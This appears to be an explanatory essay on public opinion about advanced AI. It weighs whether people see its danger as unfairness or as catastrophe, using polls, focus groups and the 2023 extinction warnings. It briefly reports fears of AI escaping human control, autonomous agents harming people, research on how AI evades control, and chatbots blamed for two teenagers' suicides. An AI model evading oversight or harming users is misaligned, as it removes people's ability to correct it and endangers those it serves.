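# How ordinary people see the danger of advanced AI, as unfairness or as catastrophe

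## The claim and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, including superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some of the scientists and executives who build AI warn that such systems could act against human wishes in ways nobody can stop, a scenario known as loss of control, and that everyone could die as a result. The wider public is also uneasy about AI, but many researchers and campaigners think ordinary people see the danger mainly as a question of who gains from AI, who loses and who decides, and much less as a possible catastrophe.

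*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this claim. It draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Men and better-off respondents were the most optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes worried more. Combining this with other research that links low income to distrust of institutions, the paper suggests that people who do well out of the present system like AI because it looks like part of that system, and that people with a grievance against the system distrust AI for the same reason. The survey does not establish this explanation. Poorer people might worry more simply because they have less to fall back on if they lose a job.

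The claim matters to people who want safety regulation, meaning rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as required testing, liability or limits on development. Politicians tend to respond to voters on issues that voters rank high, while lobbies and officials mostly decide the issues that voters rank low, and the AI industry has money to spend on lobbying. If warnings of extinction leave most voters unmoved, safety rules will lack public backing, and campaigners might do better to start from jobs or children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, makes this case but maintains that the risk is just as large even if it makes a poor slogan. Some advocates have already changed course. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) described a Bay Area gathering on how to talk to regular people about AI catastrophe. One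 speaker, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research, had concluded that the field had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people to explain it.

Someone can agree with Trippenbach and colleagues about the public and still oppose their strategy. Anton Leicht, a commentator interviewed for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, fears that a movement built on everybody's grievances would eventually drop existential risk, the one concern he thinks it should keep. He also doubts that the demands that attract popular support, such as a halt to data centre construction, make good policy.

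The bluntest form of the claim looks too strong. In polls from autumn 2026, most Americans saw a real chance of catastrophe, though more rated job loss and misuse as serious risks. Whether a subtler form is true depends on what "see the danger as" means.

### Frames

A frame is the way a person defines a problem: what the harm is, who causes it and what should be done. The idea owes much to *Framing* (Entman, 2015), a classic article on political communication first published in 1993. Entman uses "framing" to mean selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheist aggression as the moral judgement and American support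 for the other side as the remedy.

Framing can reverse a judgement even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options described lives saved, 72 percent of participants chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain. When the options described deaths, only 22 percent chose the same programme, now described as 400 people dying. Entman also cautions that a reader's frame may differ from the text's. For example, someone could read an article about rogue superintelligence and come away angry at billionaires.

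In the **distributional frame**, the danger of AI lies in who gains, who loses and who decides. This frame appears on the left and the right. City Journal reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a moratorium on new data centres so that AI would benefit everyone and "not just the wealthiest people on Earth", while James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, campaigned against "data centers that jack up our energy bills".

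Jasmine Sun, who writes the newsletter jasmi.news, described a sharper version in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). In Sun's account, AI populists regard AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", and their view depends little on whether they find ChatGPT useful. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) replies by quoting the journalist Brian Merchant, who doubts that AI populism is a new worldview and thinks people see AI as an extension of an economy they already found unfair. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who mainly objects to the economy may not care much about a law that requires companies to test their models.

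The **catastrophic frame** treats AI danger as harm to a whole society or to all of humanity. The standard example is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans. Existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but civilisation collapses for good, or humanity permanently loses power over its future.

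### Worries that fit neither frame, or both

Some objections to AI are about moral limits rather than unfairness or catastrophe. A person may think that building minds to rival our own is hubris, or "playing God", and would still think so if the profits were split equally and nobody was harmed. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), many people already feel threatened by AI's encroachment on "sacred human territory", now that machines appear to show intelligence and even empathy. This observation comes from a paper about how people debate existential risk, and is not a measure of how common the feeling is.

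Other worries concern everyday harms, such as deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), junk content and children confiding in chatbots. TNW's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026) describes how the video-editing company Kapwing reviewed 500 videos that TikTok served to a new account, as part of a larger set. Kapwing's staff sorted the videos by eye, and the company has a commercial interest in human-made video, so the figure of nearly 60% is rough.

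Everyday harm complicates the claim more than its supporters tend to admit. In the five-country survey, 60 percent of people worried about AI's effect on relationships, and 57 percent worried about jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. These fears are about everyday life, but a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot is not obviously a case of unfair distribution. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages, the ones about inequality also did poorly. "People care about what is near" and "people care about what is unfair" are separate hypotheses, and people often count evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

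The concentration of power is the hardest worry to classify as unfairness or catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks whose definitions *Unmitigated?* (2026) reproduces, describes power centralization as power and resources gathering among those who own or have access to powerful AI, which leads to unequal benefits. That is a distributional worry. But if the owners no longer needed anyone else's labour or consent, and nobody could ever remove them, humanity at large would have lost control of its future, which is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition. The catalogue has a separate entry for loss of human agency, in which people hand key decisions to AI systems until they feel powerless. A survey respondent who writes "a few companies will run everything" could mean any of these.

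Transformer goes further and calls loss of control and gradual disempowerment (the slow shift of influence from people to machines) "natural extensions of power concentration and job displacement". This is logically reasonable, but people who fear for their jobs may not make the connection themselves.

Job loss can also be seen as either unfairness or catastrophe. A clerk whose employer replaces her with software and keeps the savings has a complaint about fairness. If she expects paid work to disappear altogether, along with tax revenue and public order, she is describing the collapse of a society. Answers to a poll that lists "job loss" don't show which of the two people mean, and the MIT catalogue puts automation under "inequality and unemployment", which classes it as unfairness in advance. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how news stories and Twitter posts frame AI, treats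 existential risk, job replacement and fear as separate frames but notes that speakers combine them. For instance, a critic might express fear when discussing computer chips because of uncontrolled AI or because of environmental damage.

### The 2023 warnings and the charge of distraction

A public argument broke out in March 2023 over which danger deserves attention first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter included both frames, with the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" next to one about losing control of civilisation.

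Critics heard mostly the second question. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that four of that paper's authors objected at once to what they called "fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are already present, that they result from what people and corporations do, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploited labour. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

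Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, which placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion".

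The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI was meant to open discussion, and it did, though some of that discussion criticized the statement itself. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A day after the statement's release, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepted that AI progress might have raised the chance of a rogue system, but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that it would be reckless to focus only on present harms and equally reckless to ignore them.

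One of the critics' two accusations was about motive. They said companies profit when people believe their product is powerful enough to end the world. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) listed ways companies could benefit from this belief, including easier recruitment and friendlier regulation. They also argued that the image of two hostile camps was a caricature. The main real difference they found was over how likely uncontrollable AI is.

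The other accusation was that talk of extinction takes scarce attention away from immediate harms. Neuroscience News reported a later experiment in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This is reassuring about what individuals worry about, but less so about what legislators and funders put on their agendas, which was much of the original complaint. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026) still makes the accusation, arguing that debate about a hypothetical runaway system pushes aside questions of ownership and economic gains.

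In 2023, critics thought the catastrophic frame was too successful and feared it would crowd out their own concerns. Now both sides fear being crowded out. Leicht and others in AI safety worry that concerns about jobs and data centres will keep extinction risk out of the laws that eventually pass.

### Three readings of the claim

"The public sees unfairness, not catastrophe" could mean that people do not believe AI could cause a catastrophe. It could also mean that they believe it but rank it below other problems, or that they believe it, and may even call it serious when a pollster brings it up, but do not think of it unprompted. Campaigners would need to offer evidence to people who disbelieve it, a reason for urgency to people who rank it low, and repeated reminders to people who do not think of it unprompted.

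Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First rejects the idea that people who worry about jobs and similar troubles don't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. McCoy told Transformer that those troubles are what people feel now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the machine network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Some early evidence supports McCoy. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31.2 percent of this sample disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, 23.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent thought AI was not a threat yet. About 7 percent of the whole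 sample therefore disagreed because they denied that AI would cause extinction.

The wording probably inflated the "other problems" group, because the statement prompts people to compare AI with nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Everyone had also just read a sentence about extinction, so the survey can't show who would have thought of it on their own.

### Salience and the wording of questions

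Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they believe about it. Someone can think AI is quite likely to end in disaster and still vote based on grocery prices. In the five-country survey of 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. By April 2026, however, Sun was reporting that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue among American voters.

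How a pollster asks a question largely determines which of the three readings the answer can test. A closed question, which offers a list of answers, is good for finding out whether people will agree with an idea. But it can also introduce the idea to someone who had never considered it, and it misses any view the list omits. *What concerns people about AI*, a study that Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 participants, offered 16 concerns, including superintelligence and the possible suffering of AI systems. It left out data centres and their use of energy and water, so participants angry about electricity bills had no way to say so.

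An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, so it shows what comes to mind first. Respondents who don't mention a danger may still believe in it, and a researcher still has to decide what a phrase like "AI taking over" means. Open and closed versions of the same question can get very different answers, as the Pew Research Center found when it asked people after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most.

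A forced choice makes people pick one concern over another. Trippenbach and colleagues used an elaborate form of it, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed each respondent four at a time, 15 times over. Each time, the respondent picked the most and least compelling message. This keeps respondents from rating everything as very important, but it yields only a relative ranking. A respondent who found all four messages alarming still had to pick one as the least compelling, so a theme can finish last, as existential risk did, even among people who take it seriously.

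## What opinion polls find, and how wording changes the answer

Five national polls on AI came out in the United States between 16 September and 21 October 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the lead-up to the first poll, a researcher quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American companies to slow down together. Three of the five polls asked about the end of humanity. The headline figure was 33 percent in one and 73 percent in another, so people with very different views of public opinion can find a figure to support them.

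### Five polls in five weeks

Quinnipiac University, which polls by telephone, got the highest figure. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In response, 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). The sample was 1,202 people (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*). When Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, 52 percent worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

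Politico's poll asked people how large the risk was rather than how concerned they were. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The total is 63 percent, which most coverage rounded up to "about two-thirds". Landymore noted that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

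ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October about several possible consequences of the growth of AI, including extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of respondents who saw a "high risk" of each.

| Possible consequence | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
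| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Thirty-four percent of people saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and about as many saw a high risk that it would kill everyone.

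The other two autumn polls covered control and speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found in September that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control.

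In its most recent survey, Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults in late June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Roser reports that 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent more excited and 37 percent equally both. The question is a useful measure of mood, but the answers can't show whether a concerned person is thinking about layoffs, deepfakes or the end of the world.

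### Why the extinction figures differ so much

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 33 and 73 percent. The Politico poll's margin of error was 2.2 points, and the other samples were large enough that their margins should be a few points at most. The differences come mainly from what people agree to when they choose each answer. The table below ranks the answers by how many people gave them. It includes one earlier poll, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which the American political magazine The Argument conducted among registered voters.

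| Answer | Share | Source | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, released 30 September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 |
| Very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll | as above |
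| At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | as above |
| "High risk" of human extinction | 33% | ABC News | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 |
| "Almost certain" that AI destroys humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | as above |

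Read this way, the polls mostly agree. Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans treat extinction from AI as a serious prospect. A further quarter to a third will agree that it could happen if the claim is worded weakly enough. Quinnipiac's wording is about as weak as possible, since "could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. Roser takes the 73 percent as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean they believe the risk is large.

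People can also worry about an outcome they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty would probably not tell Ipsos that the risk is high, but could reasonably be very concerned, just as most people would be if their flight had a one in fifty chance of crashing.

Answers about extinction may also depend on which other consequences are listed with it. Respondents to the ABC poll judged extinction alongside other consequences, including hacking and job losses, which are easy to picture because they already happen. Extinction may look remote by comparison. None of these polls randomly varied the list, so the size of any effect is unknown.

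Smaller changes of wording seem to matter less than one might expect. In 2023 YouGov, a polling company, worried that its question about AI ending the human race assumed that AI could do so. It had also first asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of profound risks, which might have made people gloomier. It ran a new version that removed these problems and let people say the outcome was impossible. The result barely changed, with 18 percent very concerned, 28 percent somewhat concerned and 10 percent saying it was impossible. This is some evidence that pollsters aren't simply creating the fear, although both versions still mentioned the end of the human race.

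In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov has usually found more concern when asking about AI by name, even though anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The surveys took place at different times, which may account for part of the difference. People may also find a specific danger easier to fear than the general category it belongs to. If so, polls that name AI will find more fear of extinction than polls that ask about threats to humanity more broadly.

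How pollsters recruit respondents matters most for the extreme answers. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes produce absurd results. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 percent when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov's panel members sign themselves up, and the respondents in Politico's online poll probably did too. The finding that 17 percent told Public First the destruction of humanity is almost certain is therefore somewhat doubtful, since a few careless or joking respondents can inflate an answer like that. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, so its 33 percent is the most trustworthy single figure for the share of people who see extinction as a serious risk.

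### Jobs and hacking rank above extinction

Extinction came last of the five risks in the ABC poll, which fits the view that the public cares about fairness more than catastrophe, but the rest of the ranking doesn't fit that view very well. Hacking, a security problem, came first. Losing the ability to make decisions without AI came third, and it has more to do with human dependence than with who gets the money. Inequality, the clearest distributional concern, came fourth.

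The question also asked how high each risk is, not how much it matters. Even a researcher who is very worried about superintelligence would probably say that AI is more likely to hack a secure computer than to kill everyone. We would therefore expect the public to rank extinction as the least likely risk whether they had thought carefully about catastrophe or hardly at all.

Concerns ranked in a similar order in YouGov's survey on technology in general. In that survey, 84 percent of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about personal privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance, while 41 percent feared the end of the human race. The more common concerns were mostly about everyday harms, not about who gains from technology.

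Income is a more direct test of whether distrust of AI grows out of grievance against the present system, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggested. If it does, poorer people should be noticeably more likely to expect AI to widen inequality, but ABC News found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of this. The result doesn't refute the theory, because a rich person can predict more inequality without minding it, but it doesn't support it either. The same poll found that 57 percent of Americans think AI is bad for society, while 49 percent think it is bad for them personally and 50 percent think it is good for them, so some people evidently think AI is bad for society but good for them.

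Both options in Quinnipiac's question, human misuse and autonomous agents, describe harm to humanity, so the question doesn't show whether people see AI's danger as unfairness or as catastrophe. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus fears a catastrophe, and would be among the 52 percent who chose human misuse. The question measures whom people expect to blame. Most expect the culprit to be a person, which matters for campaigners whose case rests on machines with goals of their own. Still, a third of the country chose autonomous agents even with human misuse as the alternative.

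In *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, voters had to say whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. This is the clearest polling evidence that economic worries outweigh loss of control when people have to choose. But the economic worry may not be about fairness, since "disruption" could mean a recession that hurts everyone.

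The difference mostly disappears when people don't have to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of prioritising protections for workers. People weren't just agreeing with everything, since only about half gave promoting innovation that much importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. But "human control" can mean several things, and some respondents may have pictured a machine that nobody can switch off while others pictured a company that nobody elected.

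Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes one of the people behind these figures, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. A pollster who asked him to pick one concern would record his worry about jobs and miss what he said about robots.

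### Slow down, pause or stop

In two 2026 polls, almost two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in a February survey of 5,119 adults, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The other answers differed more. In Pew's survey, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it too slow, compared with 27 and 8 percent in AP-NORC's. But Pew also recorded 16 percent as not sure, and adding them to the "about right" and "too slow" groups gives 37 percent, close to AP-NORC's 35 percent. Unsure people seem to choose "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer, while the share who say "too fast" seems to hardly depend on the format.

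Support for stopping depends much more on the poll's format. Politico offered two positions, either that companies should pause development to reduce the risks because AI is already "good enough", or that they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The pause won by 48 percent to 31. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if a poll offered it.

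Rules are even more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Both majorities are larger than the share who worry about human survival, so many people must want safety standards for some other reason. Part of the support surely comes from the wording, since "independent safety standards" sounds good and requires no sacrifice from the respondent. The question mentioned slower development, but most Americans already wanted that.

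### Parties, age and the change since 2023

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent.

For the public as a whole, YouGov (2023) is the best baseline. In November 2023 it asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 43 percent gave one of the two most worried answers (18 percent and 25 percent). Quinnipiac's question is much easier to agree with, so its 73 percent is not evidence of a 30-point rise. YouGov's comparison of its own results over time is safer, and it shows a real increase, concentrated among liberals.

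President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but YouGov found conservatives about as worried as before, though one would expect their worry to have fallen if they were following him. His dismissals may have contributed to the split by preventing a rise in conservatives' worry, or liberals may have become more worried for reasons of their own, such as distrust of technology executives who are close to the administration. These polls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

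The size of the gap between the parties also depends on the question. The Express Tribune reports that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The gap was wider in the ABC poll, where 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think destruction almost certain.

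Inequality divides the parties more than extinction does. In the ABC poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 30 points on inequality and 16 points on extinction. Yet majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Whether concern about unfairness is partisan therefore depends on the wording. Many Republicans distrust the term "economic inequality", which Democrats use, but "job loss" is not a partisan term.

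A similar gap may have opened on speed. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so these results only suggest a change. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Harris voters wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44 percent) than wanted to carry on (40 percent).

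Young people are more pessimistic about AI than older people, although they are usually the first to adopt new technology. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that their concern has kept rising, as has worry about job losses. This fits an economic explanation, since people at the start of a career have the most working years to lose. But 67 percent of adults under 50, a higher share than average, also saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, which has little to do with the job market.

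The September warnings don't seem to have had a large immediate effect on opinion. In Roser's chart, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the figure in September was 53 percent. The "too fast" share also did not change between February and September. Fear of job losses was already widespread in the spring, when seven in ten people in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that AI would cut jobs. No pollster appears to have asked the same extinction question just before and just after the warnings, so fear of extinction may have jumped.

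### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, shows most clearly that people can believe AI is a grave danger without making it a top issue. In it, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues. Of all respondents, 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

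We can use these three numbers to work out whether voters who think AI will probably kill everyone care more about AI as a political issue. Out of every 100 voters, 27 expect extinction, and 25 of those leave AI out of their top two issues, so 2 include it. Since 6 of the 100 include it, the other 4 must be among the 73 who don't expect extinction. AI is therefore a top-two issue for 2 of the 27 voters who expect extinction (7.4 percent) and 4 of the 73 who don't (5.5 percent).

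This difference is small and may not be real. The published figures are rounded, so each could be off by up to half a point, and the 2 percent could be anything from 1 to 3. At one end of that range, about 11 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, against 3 percent of everyone else. At the other end, the figures are 4 percent and 7.5 percent, so those who expected extinction were less likely to rank AI highly. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 2 percent of the sample is only about 60 people. Despite this uncertainty, roughly nine in ten voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues.

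The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" seems too strong. Each voter could name only two issues, so someone who put AI third, behind prices and health care, would count as indifferent. Others may think that extinction is likely but a century away, or that voting can't prevent it. Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." And some people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may not believe it the way they believe that their rent is due on the first, and may be expressing dislike of AI. The poll can't distinguish between these possibilities, which call for quite different campaigns.

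Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain draws a comparison with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The magazine's results on automation offer some support for Jain's view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

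The analogy is uncomfortable for anyone worried about extinction, because job losses can arrive gradually and change people's votes along the way, but voters can't react to extinction after it happens. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. For the risk of catastrophe to become salient this way, people would have to survive a crisis serious enough to frighten them.

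### Outside the United States

Americans are not the only people who rank AI low as a problem. It also ranked low in the five-country survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues used. As in the ABC poll, the most common fears were not obviously about fairness, with relationships slightly ahead of jobs. The survey is now well over a year old, which is a long time in AI.

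*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. This is evidence against explaining worry about AI by economic insecurity alone, because many of the more excited countries are poorer than the more nervous ones. People in the more excited countries may expect AI to help their countries catch up, or they may trust their governments and companies more. But a question about excitement and nervousness doesn't show what people are nervous about, so we can't assume that worried Germans or Canadians rank jobs, hacking and extinction in the same order as worried Americans.

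## What people say in focus groups, interviews and open answers

Focus groups and questions that people answer in their own words can show who thinks of extinction unprompted, which a poll that names it can't. In most of this research, jobs come up first. Only a minority bring up the fear of machines escaping human control on their own. People who worry about their jobs don't always see the matter as political.

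### Job loss as a private problem

Participants in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people worry about dignity and the quality of work as well as the number of jobs. The talk of respect is their better evidence, because lost wages alone don't explain it. A translator whose employer keeps her on to correct a machine's drafts may feel that her skill is less valued, even if she has lost no pay. They also point out that American unemployment was only 4.2 percent at the time, but this is weak support, since people can fear losing a job next year even when jobs are plentiful now.

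Participants in these groups also cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. On Entman's definition, a full frame includes a cause and a remedy as well as a problem. Someone who responds to automation by retraining sees a problem but asks nothing of the government, and may not blame anyone. So worry about jobs doesn't by itself show that a person holds the distributional frame and sees AI as a question of fairness, although people often cite polls on job loss as evidence of this.

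Many Americans call for government action when asked who should act. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked an open question about who should address the potential harms of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In their answers, 48.9 percent named regulators or government, 46.7 percent named AI companies, and 11.6 percent named users. One person wanted a universal basic income or public job training to offset job losses.

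These results don't necessarily conflict with Seismic's. Asking people who should address the harms presupposes that somebody should, while a conversation about work lets them describe what they would do themselves. The participants in Seismic's groups may simply not have thought of political action, rather than objected to it. If so, campaigners would need to persuade them that job loss is a political problem, rather than simply that it is a problem.

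When participants in the Seismic groups gave examples of the worst outcomes, they repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose families blamed chatbots for their suicides. Raine's case reached the news in late August 2025, so the groups that discussed it had probably heard about it recently. Groups that met after the extinction warnings of September 2026 might have given other examples. The participants' examples show that people can regard an AI harm as the worst imaginable without thinking of it as unfair or as a threat to humanity.

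### The fears people write down

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), an American study, collected the views of 330 people. Its counts don't support the claim in its abstract that "the public fears AI getting out of control". That claim seems to contradict the view that people think of jobs before runaway machines.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and matched them to the American population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Each participant first described AI as if to a friend, then filled in two cards on a screen, one for fears and one for hopes. On the fear card, they rated their fear from 0 ("No fear") to 10 ("Terrified") and wrote what they were afraid of. Software grouped similar sentences, and two of the researchers then sorted the fears into themes.

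| Fear | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for people | 144 |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 |
| False information spreading | 55 |
| Uncontrollable AI | 49 |
| People becoming less inventive | 42 |
| Opaque decisions by AI | 27 |
| Biased AI | 26 |
| Relying on AI too much | 20 |
| Conscious AI | 19 |
| Less privacy | 17 |
| More conflict in the world | 17 |
| Weaker social ties | 11 |

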